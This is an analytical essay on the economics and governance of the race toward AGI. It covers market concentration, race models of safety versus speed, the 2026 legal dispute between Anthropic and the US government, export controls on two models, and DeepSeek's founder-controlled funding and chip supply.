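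The first worry comes down to simple arithmetic. If customers spend R a year on frontier models, companies keep a fraction m of it after the costs of serving and selling, and each company must spend F a year on research and training, then the number that can break even is at most

m × R ÷ F

Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's figures. At that margin, a hypothetical $300 billion market could support four companies if each had to spend a hypothetical $45 billion to stay at the frontier. If that cost doubled, the market could support only two, but if the market doubled as well, it could again support four. Price competition could also reduce the number, since halving the margin in the original example would leave room for only two.

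Even so, growth may not bring in more companies. John Sutton, another economist, argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that where companies compete by spending on quality, a bigger market mostly leads to bigger budgets, because each company has more to win. F then rises along with R. So far, frontier AI looks like this kind of market.

The price of a given task keeps falling, which works against the concentration of AI in a few companies. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. A small company that builds on someone else's model therefore gets more for its money, though it still depends on whoever trains the model.

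Renting compute also lets new companies enter the race. Anthropic reached the frontier on other companies' machines. But renting favours big customers who can plan years ahead, and a smaller company that always had to buy at short notice would struggle. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under its long contracts. That purchase and a $2 billion charge for its donation programme were the main reasons it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

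Imitation is probably the strongest of the three. Competitors who copy the leader reach the same capability later but for much less money, as DeepSeek did. This limits how long the leader can charge high prices, but it may also lead the leader to move faster, because there is less time to earn back its spending.

Concentration is clearer in hardware. Google designs the chips for just over half of the compute, by value, in the deals that Tom's Hardware added up. It therefore earns money from Anthropic's growth whichever company has the better model. Anthropic has responded with Anthropic Direct, a programme in which it leases the chips itself and outside partners provide the sites, power and operations. This reduces its dependence on cloud companies that compete with it, but the largest leases are for Google's chips.

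### A race in which safety costs speed

Korinek and Vipra use economics to study how many companies survive. Race models instead take the number of companies as given and predict how careful they will be. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known race model, *Racing to the Precipice*, at Oxford in 2013.

In a simple version of the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and 1 and chooses a safety level, also between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score gets AGI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AGI causes no disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing one.

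In one example, two teams know each other's capability and care only about winning safely themselves. Team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5. If both choose full safety, A scores −0.2 and B scores −0.5, so A wins with no risk of disaster. But B could overtake A by cutting its safety to 0.6, which would raise its score to −0.1. A would respond by cutting its own safety, and the two would keep undercutting each other until B's safety reached zero. B would then score 0.5, which A could match with a safety of 0.3 (the model gives ties to the more capable team). A would still win, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

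In this version, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second-best team. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because this lead tends to shrink, averaging 1/(n + 1) with n teams. If the teams must choose without knowing anyone's capability, including their own, each picks a safety level of 1/n.

| Teams | Average chance of disaster, capabilities known | Chance of disaster, capabilities unknown |
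| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% |
| 10 | 91% | 90% |

In this model of the race, knowing more about rivals makes things worse, because a team that can see how close its rival is knows exactly how much safety it has to sacrifice. This is in tension with the common view that companies should reveal more about their AI models. However, teams in the model of the race cannot make an agreement and check that others keep it, and allowing such checks is a large part of the purpose of openness.

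Two other quantities matter. Let e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measure how bad it is for a team when a rival builds safe AGI first. It is 0 if the team is just as happy as if it had won and 1 if the rival's success is worth nothing to it. Let μ be the range over which capabilities vary. When nobody knows the capabilities, each team chooses

safety = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

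With two teams and μ = 1, halving the enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 50% to 100%. Halving μ instead lowers safety to 25%, because when teams are similar in skill, skimping on safety decides who wins.

The percentages follow from assuming that each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit, that one winner takes everything and that a careless team loses no customers, so they aren't forecasts. If reliable AI systems sold better, some safety work would help a team win. The industry does resemble the race model's dangerous case, in which teams are close together, because several companies' systems perform almost equally well.

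### More companies, and richer ones

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't include time, so it can't show when AGI arrives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' 2026 model can, because the firms in it divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Shifting resources from safety to speed raises a firm's chance of being first and brings AGI closer, but it also raises the chance of doom.

Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both total speed and the chance of doom if AGI arrives. Each firm has a smaller chance of winning and worries more about being beaten, so the industry moves resources from safety to speed. This argument assumes a fixed pool, but a new company often attracts money that nobody would have given to the existing ones, so a merger of two companies might reduce the total money in the field.

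In the model, a firm that builds AGI can expect to gain only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, firms still race, even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. An example with invented numbers shows why racing is still rational. In the example, safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, and every firm loses 400 in a disaster, whoever causes it.

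| Chance of disaster | Expected value for the firm that wins | Expected value for a firm that loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | +50 | −40 |
| 20% | 0 | −80 |
| 30% | −50 | −120 |

At a 30% risk of disaster, each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if someone is going to build it anyway, a firm is better off winning, with a payoff of −50, than losing, with a payoff of −120. This result holds only if the firms cannot agree to stop and a disaster would hurt the losers as much as the winner.

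In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom reverses when the number of firms passes a critical size. Nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below that size. On this model, Anthropic's stock market listing therefore probably speeds up AGI, but we can't tell whether it makes AGI safer.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public competitor can each improve outcomes in some circumstances. A merger would also put AGI in fewer hands, which their model doesn't include as a harm.

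### Lenders, customers and power stations

Frontier companies spend other people's money, and those people can refuse to provide it, whereas the models treat a firm's resources as its own to spend. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Many of its suppliers are in a weaker position, and Anthropic now warns investors that capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive if those suppliers' lenders pull back. In October 2026 Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" money for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. He sells compute and may gain if smaller suppliers fail, so his claim deserves some caution, but the $213.8 billion of conditional contracts shows how much depends on such lenders.

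Customers could slow a leading company too. If they decided that last year's models were good enough, Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments in its computing contracts and would have less to spend on the next model. A fall in demand would probably first hurt the companies that have no other business. AGI might then arrive later, and Google, Meta and Microsoft would have fewer competitors. Customers might also speed up the race, since when it is close they tend to reward whoever released the best model most recently.

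Physical supply may matter more than either. If chip factories and power grids can support only so many data centres, higher bids will mostly raise prices and hardly change the field's total speed. The premium Anthropic paid for short-term compute is what we would expect in such a market. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents was arriving late. In June the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. When supply is the limit, splitting the industry into more companies speeds it up less than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model implies. A government that controls permits or chip exports then has more influence over timing than any company.

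### The claim that nobody can stop

The AI Now Institute objects to the idea that no company can leave the race because another would build AGI anyway. It thinks this "veneer of inevitability" mainly serves the companies, by keeping money flowing into chips and data centres and giving governments an excuse not to regulate the systems already in use. The institute thinks warnings about extinction have a similar effect, because they make the products look powerful and feed fears of losing to China.

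The current race has a precedent in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed by its own standards, so a government can evidently believe it is in a race for a technology that doesn't arrive.

A profitable belief can still be true, and today's systems do far more than those of the 1980s. Altman, Amodei and others have also said publicly that they would like the field to slow down, which would be odd if they only wanted to attract investors. But the critique is right that the companies created part of the pressure themselves. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Nobody is known to have forced it to sign, and no director, trustee or large investor is known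 to have objected. Competitors' spending gave its managers a strong reason to sign, which fits the market-and-state account. But because there was no known attempt to stop them, the contracts don't show whether anyone could have.

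## The US government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

The US government can pressure Anthropic in ways that no supplier or shareholder can. In February 2026 it tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of its Claude models, and punished the company for refusing. In June it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, which changed when customers could use them.

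### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic could not monitor how the military used Claude or shut the model off, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow these terms.

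In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

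The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later declared that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see it as a veto during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves the armed forces too uncertain about what their tools will do.

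### The ultimatum and the ban

On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a category that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be calling Claude a security risk in one case and essential to national defence in the other.

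Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave some agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Hegseth's announcement was much more dangerous to Anthropic than the loss of the contract. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.14% of what Anthropic expects to pay for compute in the 12 months after September 2026. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to both the military and Anthropic. If the government had enforced the announcement literally, the three companies would have had to choose between those customers, and Anthropic might have been unable to train or run its models.

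The government did not behave as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that they were "very close here". The court cited news reports from April indicating that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Anthropic's new Mythos model.

### OpenAI took the work, and its staff objected

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei called the safety arrangements in that deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Google also agreed to classified work that year. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns.

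The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that OpenAI and Google employees filed in their personal capacities. In California, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the dangers of AI. Trade associations for government contractors also supported Anthropic because they feared that the government could take similar action against their members.

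The judge in California cited both groups when she found that the government's actions would deter people from speaking. The employees may have helped Anthropic a little in court, but they did not stop their own employers from supplying the Pentagon. The dispute over Project Maven had ended similarly, with another company doing the work.

Both sides were able to walk away. The Pentagon got AI from other companies without Anthropic's two limits, and Anthropic kept those limits. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full set of bans took effect, but it took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year.

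### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic won in California in August 2026, but the case was still going on in late November. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
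| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |
| What followed | Court set the designation aside | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already suspended the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and violated the First Amendment. She also found that the government should have let Anthropic respond before punishing it, and that Hegseth had no authority to order military contractors to boycott the company.

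The designation rested on thin evidence, a four-page memo by Michael dated three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decision. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the government dropped that claim and argued that the company might sabotage a future version. The US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it for use. The judge left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic.

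The D.C. Circuit was more willing to trust the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on, because it did not want judges to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that in the final ruling, the majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product, in the legal sense, by training it not to perform certain tasks, even without a bad motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates, and on past refusals by Claude that Anthropic had since fixed.

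Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Her objection seems strong because every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority's reading would probably let a secretary of war call any of these companies a supply-chain risk if he also found that excluding it was necessary for national security.

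On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak support for a forecast.

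In the meantime, the government can make contractors stop using Claude in their federal work, but it cannot stop them from doing other business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google can therefore keep selling compute to Anthropic.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government's next move came from the Commerce Department rather than the Pentagon. On 12 June the department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Mythos 5 was the company's most advanced model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It could include these people because American export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, wherever the person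 is.

Anthropic turned both models off for every customer the same day because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The order caused the suspension, although its wording did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic plainly wanted to keep the models available. It called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

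The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon found the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find. Amazon is Anthropic's investor, supplier, reseller and competitor, so it had reasons both to help and to harm the company. No public evidence indicates that Amazon asked for a ban.

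On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. That was 18 days after the order, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the company had agreed to proactively detect and address security risks, according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. Neither side disclosed what, if anything, Anthropic had changed in Fable, so outsiders can't tell whether the suspension made the model safer.

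The order is direct evidence for the state half of the market-and-state account. Anthropic wanted to keep selling, but the government wanted it to stop and got its way within hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Until then, the US government had been better known for restricting the sale of advanced chips to China.

The order changed when customers could use a capability that Anthropic already had, and probably had very little effect on when AGI arrives. Anthropic could continue training new models during those 18 days. A longer order might have slowed its research by keeping foreign researchers away from the best models. Suppose 40% of its research staff were foreigners (an invented figure) and could do no useful work without those models. Under the simple formula used earlier for a staff walkout, research output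 would fall by about 18% if labour has a weight of 0.4, and by about 5% if the weight is 0.1. The loss would be smaller if the foreign researchers could work with older models.

The White House asked OpenAI, without ordering it, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the full public launch. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously. Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

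### What the government can do to a company

The government has at least five levers over a frontier company. In 2026 it used some of them and only threatened another.

| Lever | What the government did | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procurement | Told agencies and military contractors to drop Anthropic | One court blocked the broadest bans, and another upheld Anthropic's exclusion from the military supply chain |
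| Export control | Barred foreigners from two models | Both models went offline for about 18 days, and no court ruled on the order |
| Emergency powers | Threatened to use the Defense Production Act | Anthropic still refused, and the government did not carry out the threat |
| Licensing | Required a licence before foreigners could use the two models, but had no general licence for releases | The requirement ended on 30 June |
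| Ownership | Took no stake in Anthropic | Anthropic's prospectus lists nationalisation as a risk |

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case where licensing and export control overlap, because the June order worked by requiring a licence. Anthropic objected to the order, which gave no specific details of the danger. It says it would support a law letting the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

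Government power over AI can cover use, meaning what people do with an existing model, or pace, meaning when a company trains or releases the next one. The Pentagon wanted power over use and did not get it from Anthropic. The Commerce Department used power over pace, at least over releases, and succeeded at once. The two powers can overlap. Hegseth's boycott began as a dispute about use, but it would also have affected pace if it had cut Anthropic off from its suppliers.

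The government found it easier to stop Anthropic from doing something than to make it cooperate. A credible penalty is enough to enforce a ban, but cooperation has to be sustained because the military needs a supplier that will keep improving its models and fixing faults. The Defense Production Act might have forced Anthropic to hand over Claude, but it would have been a poor way to get the company's best work.

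Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon had lasted more than eight months by late November, but the export controls ended before any judge had ruled on them. Courts may therefore do little to check a government that issues short-lived orders, even if some of those orders are unlawful.

### How much control a state should have

The June order exposes a weakness in Bostrom's proposal for open global investment in AGI companies. Foreign shareholders could own most of a company and lose the use of its best model overnight, though they would keep their claim on its profits. Bostrom could reply that a government would hesitate to shut out foreigners if its allies owned large stakes, but Anthropic already had foreign customers, and they did not prevent the order.

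Others want the state to do much more. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. A single national project could guard its models more closely than several companies do, and it could slow down without losing to a domestic rival. It would also give the government control over how AGI is used and how fast it is developed.

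In a Forethought essay, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue against merging Western AGI efforts into one project. They mainly worry that it would concentrate too much power, and they doubt that its security benefits are as clear as supporters think. The Pentagon dispute illustrates the worry. Anthropic had its own money, lawyers and customers, so it could refuse in public and sue. Objectors inside a government project could resign, but secrecy rules might keep the public from learning why.

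The dispute also shows that one company's refusal achieves little when several companies can build such models. If Anthropic had been the only one, its refusal would have left the Pentagon without them, but the government would then have had a much stronger reason to take the company over.

A government can also gain control of AI companies gradually without owning them, which some analysts call soft nationalisation. It might start by setting security rules, then review each release, and later decide who may use the strongest models. The US government did something close to the last two in June 2026, when it approved Fable's return and a list of organisations that could use Mythos. Such control is quick to introduce and easy to reverse, but hard to oversee because officials and companies settle much of it in private. It also concentrates power, because officials choose which customers get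 the best models first, even if several companies build them.

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) compares scenarios in which countries centralise AGI development with others in which it is spread more widely. The events of 2026 don't fit neatly into either group, because several American companies were building the models but one government could decide who used them.

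History can give only a rough idea of how likely the US government is to take fuller control. The army ran the Manhattan Project, while Bell Labs, part of a private telephone company, invented the transistor. Researchers can use such cases to estimate a base rate, which is how often the government controlled major innovations in the past, but few innovations are similar enough to AGI to include. Suppose the government had controlled 3 out of 12. The base rate would be 25%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The count also depends on what "control" means. If it required ownership, Fable 5 would count as a private product, even though the Commerce Department's order kept it off the market for 18 days.

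## DeepSeek, an AGI company funded by one owner

Until June 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek had taken no money from outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held nearly 90% of it, according to unnamed people cited in Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, and his hedge fund paid for the research. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had to bargain with the companies that supplied their money and computers. Liang had his own money and computers from the start, so if funders decide when AGI arrives and how few hold it, he should have been able to make those decisions himself.

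### From share trading to AGI

In the mid-2010s Liang co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses machine learning to choose its trades. The fund built its own computing clusters and reportedly acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their export in October 2022. In 2023 Liang started DeepSeek with the chips, the fund's profits and some of its engineers. The company's stated goal was AGI. He told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that year that he had talked to venture capitalists, but they wanted an early product and a way to sell their shares, and he wanted to do research first.

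With no investors to satisfy, DeepSeek could spend months on ideas that might fail. One was multi-head latent attention, which lets a language model answer using much less memory by compressing its record of the text it has already read. Liang said in 2024 that a young researcher had the idea out of personal interest and that a team then spent several months making it work. The technique helped make DeepSeek's V2 model, released that May, unusually cheap to run. DeepSeek charged little more than its costs for V2. It also published the model's weights, partly because Liang thought that secrecy would not protect a lead for long and that openness attracted good researchers.

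He mostly hired recent graduates and doctoral students from Chinese universities, and said that nobody on the V2 team had come back from abroad. Staff could use the computing cluster without asking permission. His hiring counts somewhat against the labour account. The Brookings essay relayed the claim that perhaps only 100 people knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, yet DeepSeek got close to making one without hiring them. However, its recruits could learn a lot from what those people had published.

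### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with a technical paper that put the model's training cost at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
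| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would take about 54 days to complete the main stage of training. It stated in the paper that the published cost covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the machines. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost $61 million, 11 times the published figure. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, though outsiders can't check that estimate.

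The $5.6 million figure became famous a month after V3's release, when DeepSeek published R1, a model built on V3 that reasons step by step before answering. DeepSeek's app topped the download charts, and global markets lost about $1 trillion, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Many commentators compared the figure with the billions that American companies were spending each year, although those billions paid for years' worth of chips, staff, failed experiments and serving customers, while DeepSeek's figure covered a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, which suggests that DeepSeek's figure omits much of the cost of developing a model.

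A fairer comparison is with another company's final training run. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in January 2025 that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the previous June, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. By that figure DeepSeek spent several times less, which is impressive but far from the hundredfold saving many people imagined. Amodei argued that the cost of reaching a given capability was already falling at about that rate. He was a competitor calling for tighter chip controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement.

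DeepSeek's real savings may also have helped its rivals, because DeepSeek published its methods. A company with 50 times as many chips could use them to train a much larger model.

### Outside money on Liang's terms

In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), of which Liang reportedly supplied 20 billion. Most of the other investors had to put their money into a partnership he manages. They got no votes and could not sell for five years. The exception was China's state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which bought shares directly, with votes and no lock-up. These terms come from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify them, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. Mint reports that the state fund had planned to lead the round but invested only about $150 million, or 2% of the total.

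DeepSeek reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan in a second round in the autumn, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). The company has not disclosed the amount, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Public company records are firmer evidence of who owns DeepSeek. The stakes below date from 17 November 2026 and come from 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

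| Shareholder | Stake | Who is behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership | 49.70% | Probably mostly Liang |
| Liang in his own name | 25.60% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership | 17.27% | Second-round investors; Liang's firm manages it |
| Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership | 7.04% | First-round investors; Liang's firm manages it |
| National AI fund | 0.39% | The Chinese state |

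*DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports that Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages the two investor partnerships. Together, his own shares and the partnerships' shares make up 49.9% of the company. An estimate in IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* puts his total economic interest at about 67.4%, which is possible only if he owns at least 70% of the Ningbo partnership. If he also directs that partnership's votes, he controls more than 99% of the company.

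State-linked companies reportedly supplied 27% of the second round. That would give them a little under 5% of DeepSeek, but *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that investors in the partnership again got no votes. The company records also show that the national AI fund bought more shares directly in November. At the round's valuation, those shares would have cost about 1 billion yuan, roughly what the fund invested in June.

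Citing unnamed sources, *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek vetted prospective investors, showed them few documents and refused almost every request to change the terms. One state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through such a structure.

Commercial pressure grew anyway. Some first-round investors urged DeepSeek to find more ways to charge users. In September Liang told investors that annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, according to unnamed sources in Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. He once said he was in no hurry to list the company, but DeepSeek has since hired a finance chief and an investment bank, and it hopes to sell shares in Shanghai early in 2027.

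Liang may have concluded that AGI would cost more than a hedge fund could earn. In May 2026 he repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to AGI, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The two rounds together raised about $23 billion, a third of what Anthropic expects to pay for compute in a single year.

### Chips that two governments ration

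Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never money. In October 2022, the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections between chips, and the United States banned that too a year later. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Export controls therefore slow a company only after a delay, because it can keep using the chips it already has.

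Beijing also restricts the supply of AI chips. Donald Trump said in 2026 that China had largely refused to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own", according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. The policy has helped Chinese chipmakers, which now have 41% of the domestic market for AI chips, according to an industry estimate in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

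The policy may have slowed DeepSeek, even though the government wanted its leading AI company to succeed. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the report, the attempts failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model.

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, according to an AFP caption in trend's *DeepSeek erhält 12 Mrd. Dollar für KI-Entwicklung*. That was 15 months after R1, though DeepSeek had updated V3 in between. V4.1-Flash followed in September, according to Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). Outsiders can't say how much of the wait for V4 was due to chips and how much to ordinary research problems.

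V4 runs on Huawei chips, but running a model is easier than training one. In October, sources told the *Wall Street Journal* that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia for its most complex training and was moving more of the work to Huawei. On 1 December, DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, which spares other Chinese companies much of the work of adapting to them. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes analysts who see this as proof that Chinese hardware can support high-performance AI services. The article doesn't show whether DeepSeek could train its next model without Nvidia.

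Scarce chips also make money less useful, since Liang could offer twice as much and still not get more of the chips he wanted. An analyst cited in Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* thinks DeepSeek has no reason to match American budgets while it can't buy the best American hardware.

### Staff who need permission to travel

In 2026 Chinese agencies began requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to get approval before going abroad, according to unnamed sources in *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The authorities reportedly choose people by their importance to the country, regardless of rank. In September, Bloomberg's sources said the rule now covered some executives' spouses and children, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку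 технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

The government has also acted openly. On 15 September it introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to the country's industrial or technological security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). It also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

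A DeepSeek engineer who can't leave the country can still go to Alibaba or Tencent, but she can't bargain with an offer from Meta. These travel limits keep knowledge in China in the short run, but they may also persuade ambitious students to leave before anyone considers them important, and discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home.

### What published weights spread

V3 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fit in the memory of nine H800 chips, which a university or a medium-sized company could afford, though serving many users would take more chips. Repeating V3's training on those nine chips would take about 35 years. Outsiders can use the weights to run, study and adapt V3, but DeepSeek did not release the training text with them.

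DeepSeek published V3 and people all over the world have copies, so no government could take it offline the way the American order did with Fable 5. This protects users from a company or state that wants to cut them off, but it also means nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

How much power open models take from the leading companies depends on how far behind they are. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Since most leading Chinese models had open weights and the leading American ones did not, this is also a rough measure of the lag between open and closed models. A more direct comparison by Epoch in October 2025 put that lag at about three months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated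 it at four to eight months in December 2025.

The lag for a particular skill may differ from these averages. In hacking, defenders have roughly the length of the lag to fix the flaws a closed model can find before anyone can run a similar model without safeguards. The same lag may also matter more as progress speeds up. If models improve twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic's on well-specified tasks, a seven-month lead gives a company the same advantage that a 14-month lead used to. Comparing release dates also misses any unreleased models that companies use internally.

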